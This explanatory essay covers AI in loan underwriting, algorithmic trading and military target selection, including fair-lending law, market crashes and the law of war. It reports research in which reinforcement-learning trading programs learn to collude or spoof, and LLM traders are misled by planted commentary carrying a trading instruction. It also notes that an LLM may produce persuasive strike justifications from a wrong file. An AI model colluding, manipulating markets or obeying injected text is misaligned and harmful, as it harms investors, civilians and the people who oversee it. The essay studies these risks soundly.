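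Loans that people underwrote earned a profit of 26.4%, and loans that the machine underwrote earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2%. The machine's loans were also 1.6 points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8%. The default figures imply that nearly a quarter of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, so this was a risky part of the market. People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the human underwriters fell behind, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. This runs against the common advice to automate the easy cases and keep people for the hard ones.

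Some of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, an underwriter could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate and win the loan from rival lenders. The human underwriters' loans just under 125% went to riskier people at lower rates, and after three years the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 points lower. Jansen and colleagues read this as a conflict of interest, since underwriters who want to win business have a reason to cluster bad loans under the limit, an incentive that did not apply to the software.

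The experiment measured success by the lender's profit, part of which came from charging borrowers more. The machine's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, which adds about $88 in the first year of a $20,000 loan. Random assignment made the two sets of applications comparable, but the loans each side won may differ in unrecorded ways. Indarte (2021), in comments on *Rise of the Machines*, also questioned how far the results apply outside this firm.

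These results may not apply to a crisis either. Khoei asks why so many lenders keep human underwriters if automation works so well, proposes that they act as a safeguard when conditions change suddenly, and tests this idea on the COVID-19 pandemic. A model trained on the years before 2020 had no data on lockdowns, and a waiter and a nurse with identical files in February had very different prospects by April. Underwriters had no experience of lockdowns either, but they could take the news into account. An experiment in ordinary times provides little evidence about the risk of a rare, large failure, which made the machine the worse choice in the invented example of 1,000 cases.

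The evidence on access to credit is encouraging. Khoei cites work by Gao, Yi and Zhang finding that automated underwriting could expand lending without making default more likely. Howell and colleagues reported in 2024 that traditional American banks lent more to Black-owned firms when they automated their processing of emergency pandemic loans. Automation made small loans worth processing and removed some human bias. However, the government carried the credit risk on those loans, so the banks did not need to predict who would repay.

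### Who gains from a better prediction

A more accurate model does not help every applicant, because it spreads out the estimates of risk. Some people who used to look average now look safe, and others look risky. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared predictions of default on American mortgages from traditional statistical models and from machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simple model of the mortgage market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between and within groups.

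The change has two possible explanations. The new model may be more flexible, and so capture real relationships between debt, income and default that the old one missed. Or it may triangulate, that is, work out a borrower's ethnicity from a combination of permitted facts and then use it. Flexibility accounted for most of the change. Forbidding lenders to use particular facts would therefore have done little to narrow the gap, and the lenders modelled in the study would have had a sound commercial reason for every price they set.

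Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise*, found a different problem, that the scores themselves are less accurate for some people. They linked credit records for 50 million anonymised consumers to data on mortgages, income and ethnicity. To estimate how people who were refused a mortgage would have repaid it, they looked at whether those people kept up with other debts, such as car loans. This is an imperfect substitute, but among people who did get mortgages, defaulting on other debts was closely correlated with defaulting on the mortgage.

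The study's main measure of accuracy is the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays. On that measure, a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, did 7% to 9% worse for minority or low-income applicants. Fitting a separate model to each group hardly helped, even with advanced machine learning and hundreds of facts from each file, because the problem was in the data. Differences in the files, such as few loans, few years of history or little variety of accounts, explained about half of the gap. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes in its account of the study that thin files with one or two blemishes were especially hard to assess.

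Suppose two applicants each have a true default risk of 6%, and the lender's cut-off is 9%. The first has fifteen years of loans and cards on file, and the lender's model scores him at 6%. The second has only one card, opened last year, so the model gives her the average for people with similar files, which is 12%. Only the first applicant gets the loan.

A lender can refuse everyone with little credit history without making a mistake by its own standards. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 10. A loan with a 6% risk of default is then worth 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34 on average, and one with a 12% risk is worth 0.88 − 1.20 = −0.32. Now suppose 100 applicants have little credit history, half with a true risk of 6% and half with 18%. If the lender can't tell them apart, each looks like a 12% risk, and lending to all of them would lose 32. Refusing them all gives up the 17 that the 50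 lower-risk borrowers would have brought in, but nobody records that loss.

More realistically, her file carries some information, and the model blends it with the group average. If her own record gets a weight w, her score is 6w + 12(1 − w), which is below the 9% cutoff only if w is more than one half. With a weight of 0.4, she scores 9.6% and is still rejected. Noise can also help applicants. If the average for thin files were 7% and the lender relied on it alone, it would approve everyone with a thin file, including people whose true risk was 18%. Noise hurts good applicants when their group's average risk is above the cutoff, which is more likely for groups with lower incomes.

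A refusal also leaves an applicant with little credit history, since she cannot show that she repays loans if she cannot get one. Other lenders that buy the same score will probably refuse her too, even if the score is wrong. Human loan officers were inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, but an applicant could at least try another branch.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that if credit scores were equally precise for all groups, the gap in mortgage approvals would shrink by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people it already made economic sense to accept. The estimate comes from a simulation that leaves out interest rates, and no lender has tried the change. But it suggests that collecting more data, such as rent payments and bank account cash flow, on people with thin files would be a cheaper remedy than building a better model. A lender could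 also approve some of these applicants at random to learn from them. In the example, 100 such loans would lose 32. If they revealed a signal that separated good borrowers from bad, the lender would recover that loss over about the next 190 applicants with thin files.

### Proxies and the American rule change of 2026

A lender that never asks about race can still treat people differently by race. Proxy discrimination happens when a permitted fact, such as a postcode or the shops where someone uses a card, stands in for a forbidden one. Sometimes a person picks the proxy on purpose, but a machine-learning model can also use one that nobody chose, because it is trained to use whatever improves its predictions.

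For decades, Regulation B, which implements the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), covered both cases through the "effects test", also called disparate impact. A policy that looked neutral could break the rules if it hit a protected group harder without adequate business justification. That gave lenders a legal reason to look for models that predicted equally well with a smaller gap between groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the regulation, removed the test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026. The CFPB's page on Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*, now says the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

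The new rule still bars proxies, but only those "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics, as quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). This limit matters more for software than for loan officers, because a model has no intentions that a court could examine, and the engineers who trained it may never have thought about the proxy it learned. An applicant would struggle to prove a case unless somebody wrote down a discriminatory purpose.

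The CFPB argues that Congress never put an effects test in the Act's text, and that regulators had inferred one from the legislative history. Opponents reply that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court has read the same phrase in employment law as covering effects. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The first challengers did not ask the court to suspend it while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). One of the plaintiffs, SolasAI, sells software that detects bias in credit models, so it has a commercial stake in the old rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback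 of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents both plaintiffs.

Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims in the meantime. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. New Jersey has also adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The objection has some force, since a lender can hardly narrow a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each. There is also no agreement on which gap to narrow, because different measures of fairness conflict, a problem better known from bail scores.

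Outsiders will also have less data on lending decisions. In May 2026 the CFPB cut back a separate rule on small-business loans, dropping the requirement for lenders to report their prices and their reasons for refusals.

### The duty to give reasons

Lenders must still explain a refusal to the applicant after these changes. Regulation B requires them to state the principal reasons specifically, so a lender cannot simply tell the nurse that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB, in its official interpretation, considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB repeated this standard in *Circular 2023-03* (2023).

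A lender using a scorecard can easily explain a refusal by listing the facts that lost the applicant the most points. In a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, the effect of one fact depends on the others, and different methods of measuring each fact's contribution can give different reasons for the same refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders using such models must still give reasons. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. A year later it issued a new one with the same message, according to *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) in the trade magazine National Mortgage Professional. The duty to give reasons comes from the regulation, so it never depended on either circular.

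LLMs make the reasons for a decision easier to write but harder to trust, because an LLM asked why the lender refused the nurse will produce a clear, polite paragraph whether or not it matches what the scoring model did. The safe approach is to compute the reasons from the scoring model and use the LLM, if at all, only to put them into plain words.

Lenders object that giving applicants precise reasons for a refusal helps them cheat. Some reasons do, for instance by showing an applicant which figure to inflate. But if she is refused because she owes too much on her cards, the obvious response is to pay some of it off, which makes her a safer borrower. The worry is strongest for facts that predict default without causing it, such as the time of day someone applies, and applicants also have most reason to resent being judged on those facts.

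### When the score is the decision

Nobody can explain a decision without knowing the reasons for it. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA what it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

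The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that calculating a score was not such a decision.

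The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. It judged the score's effects from the German court's finding that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. It held that producing the score is itself the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority and SCHUFA had real authority, and the Court attached the legal duties to real authority.

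It also gave the practical reason that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation. The bank could not give one either, because it generally did not know how the score was calculated.

Article 22 in effect prohibits automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the safeguards must include the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The Court left the German judges to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was an adequate authorisation, though they had already voiced serious doubts. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use.

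The ruling did not specify how much SCHUFA had to reveal. The same court addressed that question in February 2025, in an Austrian case where a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that handing over a formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

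A bank would find it difficult to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk confirm each score, because the Court's test is how strongly the outcome follows the score in practice, and it still follows closely if the clerk confirms nearly everything. Even a conscientious reviewer may be of little use to the woman with one credit card, because a reviewer with the same thin file has no better grounds than the model for putting her risk at 6%. If the reviewer can accept two years of rent receipts and bank statements, the estimate may move below the cut-off, though it probably would not for an applicant with fifteen years of history and a score of 12%. A lender with few underwriters would therefore do well to send them the refusals with thin files first and let them ask for more evidence.

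## Trading and the stability of markets

A bad loan mostly hurts the lender and the borrower, but a bad order in a financial market can move a price that thousands of other firms rely on. Some of those firms run software that reacts within milliseconds. A single small trade is still one of the easier decisions to hand to a machine, but the effects of many machines trading with one another are much harder to predict.

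### From signal to order

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 600,000 shares in a company, and about 6 million of the company's shares are traded each day. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the fund gives the job to its broker's software. A forecasting model estimates how many shares the market will trade in each part of the day. An execution algorithm uses the forecast to cut the order into small slices, so that the fund never accounts for much more than a tenth of the trading. A router then picks an exchange for each slice.

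Before a slice of an order reaches the exchange, separate software checks it against fixed limits that apply whatever the AI recommends. These usually include a maximum order size, a price collar that blocks orders too far from the latest price, and a cap on the firm's total position. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, found that firms most often use AI in the forecasting step. In one of its examples, a currency dealer uses an LLM to turn news and central bank statements into a trading signal. The dealer keeps the LLM several steps away from its clients, partly because the model is too slow to quote prices.

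A trading program with a fixed rule, such as "sell a tenth of the volume", follows that rule even in conditions its author never imagined. A program trained by reinforcement learning develops its own rule by trying actions and repeating the ones that are rewarded. FMSB warns that such a program could learn to place large orders and quickly cancel them to get its other orders filled. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, and it could emerge without anyone programming it.

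LLM agents work from instructions in ordinary language. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira put such agents in a simulated stock market and found that they could trade, and that their trading was very sensitive to their instructions. Because the agents have no explicit rule or objective function for a risk manager to inspect, a firm has to test how they behave, and may have to test them again whenever somebody rewords the instructions.

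### How much authority AI had in 2026

Large firms gave AI little independent authority over trades in the first half of 2026. FMSB reported in February that no market-facing AI was fully autonomous and that firms were not known to use generative AI, which includes LLMs, in direct trading. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that it had found little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously.

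However, Breeden and the FSB both cite the FMSB review for this point, and the review draws on discussions with the industry body's members. It is good evidence about large dealers but much weaker evidence about small hedge funds, cryptocurrency traders or amateurs who connect an LLM to a brokerage account.

Larger firms are also moving towards delegating more to AI. The FSB describes institutions exploring agents that scan the news, generate a signal and prepare the trade instructions, which could leave a person with little to do except approve the trade. According to Euronext, a Cambridge survey found that 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, though the term covers back-office work as well as trading.

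Breeden said that AI agents in payments mostly recommend products, and the customer still makes the payment. Technology and payment companies are working to automate that last step, so that someone could tell an agent to refill the fridge. Nobody has settled how a customer should authorise a long series of purchases, or who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing.

The use of AI has gone further in fraud control. The FSB describes a large bank whose AI agent looks for new scams and proposes rules for detecting them. Staff approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. Staff can check a list of rules but not millions of payments a day, and a bad rule is easy to withdraw.

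### The flash crash of 2010

Automated trading caused trouble long before LLMs. On 6 May 2010, with investors already worried about Greek debt, an American fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. They reported that high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's algorithm sold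 faster.

The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in them for five seconds, and afterwards buyers returned and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had paused their own systems because the prices looked wrong. With few real offers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices had recovered within about twenty minutes.

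Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion and cite the crash as an example of algorithms with similar rules acting together. In the official account, one badly designed instruction was at least as important. The fund's rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, which is usually true but was false that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, though their ordinary trading still contributed to the crash.

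Deception may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day it happened. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists still dispute how much his orders mattered.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. In the summer of 2012 it updated its order-routing software, which ran on eight servers, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function.

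When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders. The SEC later found that 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million. Outside investors rescued it that week, and a rival took it over the following year.

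Knight's staff had chances to stop the faulty software. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. The software used no AI and followed its code exactly. A learning system would have been harder to diagnose, because the engineers would have had no faulty line of code to find.

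### Pauses, limits and kill switches

Regulators responded to the flash crash mainly with circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move too far. In June 2010 American exchanges began pausing trading for five minutes in any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013 a stricter scheme set a moving band around each share's recent average price and blocked trades outside it. A separate breaker covers the whole stock market and stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. It stopped trading four times in March 2020.

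Circuit breakers can also do harm. On 24 August 2015 American circuit breakers halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to value funds whose holdings they could not trade. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. It had closed the market early on two of its first four days, apparently because investors hurried to sell before the halt.

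Order limits and kill switches are better suited to a failure like Knight's. An order limit blocks a faulty order before it reaches the exchange, and a kill switch cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. The SEC had already adopted a rule in 2010 requiring brokers to have automatic pre-trade limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch.

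These controls suit AI well because they work even if nobody understands the model. FMSB argues that attempts to explain complex models will reach practical limits, and that firms should put more effort into monitoring outputs and setting independent limits. It adds that the risk would change if firms used AI in the controls themselves. Another weakness is that each limit covers a single firm, so ten firms can all stay within their limits while selling the same shares at the same moment. Order limits also wouldn't catch a group of programs that had learned to trade less than they should.

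### Algorithms that learn to collude

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, showed in simulations that trading programs can learn to collude. In their basic set-up, two programs trade a new asset in each round, and both know what it will be worth at the end. The more they trade on that knowledge, the closer the price moves to the true value and the less profit is left. A cartel would therefore trade less than competitors would.

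The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. For each situation, the program keeps an estimate of how much every possible trade is worth. After a trade it updates the estimate:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit this round + discounted value of the best next move).

Each program usually picked the trade it estimated to be best and occasionally tried one at random. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. Their only inputs were the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price.

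Dou and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each kind of market and measured collusion on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). In a market with little random trading and many investors who ignore short-term news, the programs reached about 0.75 and earned roughly 10% more than they would have under full competition. The programs used the previous price as a signal. If it had moved only moderately, both traded cautiously. When the researchers pushed the price further than usual, both traded aggressively for about two rounds and then became cautious again, much as a cartel punishes a member who cheats. When the researchers hid the previous price, collusion fell to zero.

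In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs still colluded, but through a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program estimates the value of an aggressive trade at 100 and a cautious one at 98. If the aggressive trade loses 300, the program lowers its estimate for that trade to 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 300 = 96, leaving aside the value of future rounds. It now chooses the cautious trade and rarely tries the aggressive one again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain of 500 would have raised the estimate to 104, but the program would then have repeated the trade and corrected the mistake. Dou and colleagues call this flaw "artificial stupidity". It leads both programs to trade cautiously, which raises their profits.

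Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. The complaint about the word is fair, but other investors still lose out, because the more the programs colluded, the harder it was to trade without moving the price and the further prices strayed from true values. Competition law mostly depends on finding communication or shared intent, so it would probably miss this behaviour.

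The stronger doubt is whether collusion would happen in a real market. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, in a market whose basic features stayed fixed. Collusion also weakened as the number of informed traders rose. Dou and colleagues reply that firms commonly train trading programs in simulated markets, where billions of rounds are practical. But the programs in the study learned against each other, whereas rival firms would train theirs separately. The simulations show that collusion can arise without a conspiracy, but they are weak evidence that it is common.

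### Experiments with LLM traders

LLMs are trained on a great deal of writing about finance, and in calm conditions this seems to help. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that LLMs in an experimental market paid more attention than people to what an asset was worth, behaved more alike and did not produce the large price bubbles that human traders do.

Lee (2026) describes a herding experiment that copies an earlier laboratory study of human traders. Each of 32 AI agents, whose choices come from the averaged answers of four LLMs, receives a private hint about an asset and sees what earlier traders did. The agents relied mainly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people had. When explicitly told to maximise profit, however, they copied other traders in cases where copying was profitable, which happens when earlier traders are probably well informed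 and the price does not yet reflect what they know. An investment fund would presumably ask for profit, so the agents' behaviour under that instruction may be closer to real use than the main result.

Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They varied the shares of LLM traders and "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The more LLMs took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The researchers then gave every LLM eight pieces of commentary in each round, all asserting that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only LLMs trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three did so every time when the commentary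 was neutral.

The test was harsh because every agent saw the same text, including commentary with an instruction to trade on the lower figure, and none could look for another source. Real traders disagree about the news and can check it. Still, a forger who wanted to move a market would try to create similar conditions, and would only need to get the forgery into the sources that most agents read.

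### Ten firms and one mistake

When many decision makers rely on similar models, they can all be wrong at once. This is called correlated error, and it changes the risk even if no individual model gets worse. Suppose ten firms each have a 5% chance of making a particular mistake, such as selling on a false report. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten make it is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. If they all use the same model and it reacts identically, the probability is 5%.

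A single firm selling by mistake does little damage because others buy. Damage grows faster than the number of sellers, since each sale lowers the price for the next seller. In the table, damage is assumed to grow with the square of the number of sellers, so one mistaken firm causes 1 unit of damage and ten cause 100. In the middle row, half of each firm's risk is assumed to come from a shared source, such as the same news feed.

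| Arrangement | Average number of firms wrong | Chance that at least one is wrong | Chance that all ten are wrong | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 0.5 | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion | 0.7 |
| Half of the risk shared | 0.5 | 25% | 2.5% | 2.8 |
| One shared model | 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 5.0 |

Average damage is about seven times as high when firms share a model as when their models are independent. But an auditor who checked any one firm would find the same 5% error rate in every row. Firms that share a model would even look safer for long periods, because 95% of the time none of them makes the mistake.

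Ross and colleagues measured how far this applies to LLMs. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response that the gap between price and true value explained. What remained was substantially correlated across models. If N models each have leftover variation σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, their average has a variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N.

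Adding models shrinks the second term but does not change the first. In the experiment σ² was 0.021 and the first term was 0.010, so ten models would still have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 for ten independent models. The ten models therefore reduce variance only as much as about 1.9 independent ones would. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of security failures in LLM trading systems, cites a lower figure from a prediction market, where ten LLM forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

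More capable models were also more alike, and two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. If this holds up, a regulator could not solve the problem by making banks buy from different suppliers. The evidence is thin, though, because seven models yield only 21 pairs, and the pairs overlap. The leftover variation also includes sensible responses to price trends and analysts' views, which good traders might share, so it is not all error.

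### Could AI speed up a crisis?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* that AI could make crises faster and more severe. Their argument starts from a choice that every bank faces when markets fall, whether to sell or hold. Suppose a bank owns bonds worth 100 if everyone holds. If the bank holds while others sell, it ends up with 80. If it sells, it gets 97 when the others hold and 90 when they sell too. If q is the chance that the others will sell, holding is worth 100 − 20q on average and selling is worth 97 − 7q, so the bank should sell once q passes 3/13, or about 23%.

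Each bank therefore tries to guess what the others will do, and each sale gives the next bank more reason to sell. People take hours or days to decide to sell, and some hesitate or trust a colleague at another bank. AI systems that watch the same data could decide almost simultaneously. A crisis that once took days might then take minutes or hours, leaving a central bank little time to lend. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to calm markets when it concludes that a shock will pass, since it would buy while people were still worrying. Small disturbances would then become less common, but large ones would be more severe.

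The opposing argument is that panics are worse when traders know little, and well-informed traders can end them by buying what others sell too cheaply. The LLM experiments support this as long as the information is accurate. Panics can also move fast without AI, as when depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023. But better information calms a market only when the panic is a mistake. In the bond example, a perfectly informed bank that expects the others to sell is right to sell too. Borrowing makes this worse, because a fund that has borrowed heavily must sell when prices fall, regardless of its model's output. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 countries about both growing leverage and the risks of frontier AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

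There is little real market data on how AI trading affects stability. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more during the turmoil of March 2020, which could be a sign of herding, but they are a tiny part of the market.

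Supervisors are now running their own simulations. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank of England is testing whether AI agents could herd and amplify a sell-off. A parliamentary committee had earlier accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the British and German central banks to study LLM agents as portfolio managers in an artificial market. It had published no results by June. Central banks could also use AI to monitor the real market, and Breeden suggested a "digital twin" of the financial system for testing scenarios. Danielsson and Uthemann go further and propose that supervisors run AI systems that can query firms' systems directly, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically.

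Firms have guidance but few new obligations. The FSB has finalised 12 sound practices for adopting AI, covering matters such as testing, human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers. The consultation version described them as a menu, not an international standard. In *AI in capital markets*, the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) wants authorities to define who is accountable before firms deploy trading agents at scale.

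Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Someone would have to decide within minutes whether the models were faulty or reacting correctly to bad news. Stopping every agent would also stop the ones that were buying, and firms that expected the switch might sell early to avoid being trapped, as Chinese investors seem to have done in 2016. A switch aimed only at the faulty agents would avoid this, but an exchange would need to know which model each order came from, and it cannot tell that from the broker's name on the order.

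## Choosing military targets with AI advice

Armed forces have delegated less of the final decision to machines than trading firms have. In most planned attacks, software helps find, rank and describe the targets, and an officer approves each strike. An air force may never learn that it hit the wrong building, so it matters a great deal what the officer knows when approving the strike and how much time there is to question that information.

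### From sensor data to strike

Suppose American planners want to destroy an enemy navy's missile stores. They begin with detection. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted messages produce far more material than analysts can review, so image-recognition models mark anything that looks like a vehicle, a launcher or a new building. One model marks a long, low building beside a naval base.

The next task is to identify the building, which could be a missile store, a garage or a canteen. Analysts compare the image with other sources, which Palantir's Maven Smart System puts on one screen. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone footage, radar data and signals intelligence and classifies what they show. According to Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about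 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, it was correct less than 30% of the time. Image recognition has improved since then, but a model's confidence can still be a poor guide to its accuracy. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence.

If analysts conclude that the building is a missile store, they nominate it for a list of proposed targets, giving its coordinates, a reason for attacking it and a priority. AI has changed this stage the most. Maven uses Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to rank targets by strategic importance. Maven also recommends weapons based on stockpiles and past results against similar targets, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. Staff used to spend hours preparing such a list. Before the 2026 attack on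 Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials.

Lawyers then check whether the attack would be lawful. Specialists in civilian harm may also map the surroundings, estimate who will be there and look for safer ways to attack, such as striking at night. Military Times reports that Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes. This saves time, but the draft relies on the information in the target's file. If the file lists a school as a barracks, the LLM may produce a competent argument for attacking the school as a barracks.

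A commander approves or rejects the strike, and a crew carries it out. Finally, analysts compare images from before and after to see whether the attack worked and whom else it harmed. Maven supports this stage too, according to *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian business weekly *Banker*. People and models need data from these assessments to improve, but assessment is the easiest stage to put off when there are more targets to strike the next day.

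### What the law of war requires

Three duties apply to every attack. Distinction requires forces to attack only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian buildings. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions states these duties most fully. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core duties as binding.

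Each duty combines prediction with judgement.

| Duty | What a model can estimate | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The chance that the building is a missile store | How sure to be before attacking |
| Proportionality | How many civilians are likely to be inside, and what the blast would do | Whether that harm is excessive for the military gain |
| Precaution | How much another day of watching would reduce the uncertainty | How much delay, or risk to one's own side, is reasonable |

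Suppose Maven puts the chance that the building is a missile store at 90%, and analysts think there is a 30% chance that ten civilian cleaners are inside. The expected number of civilian deaths is then up to three. To use the threshold rule to decide whether to attack, somebody would also have to set a value on the cleaners' lives relative to the missiles, and the law does not specify one. Its central terms are "excessive" and "feasible", which leave the commander to do the weighing. If an officer accepts an LLM's weighing without thinking, the officer has delegated this judgement as well as the prediction.

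### A thousand targets in a day

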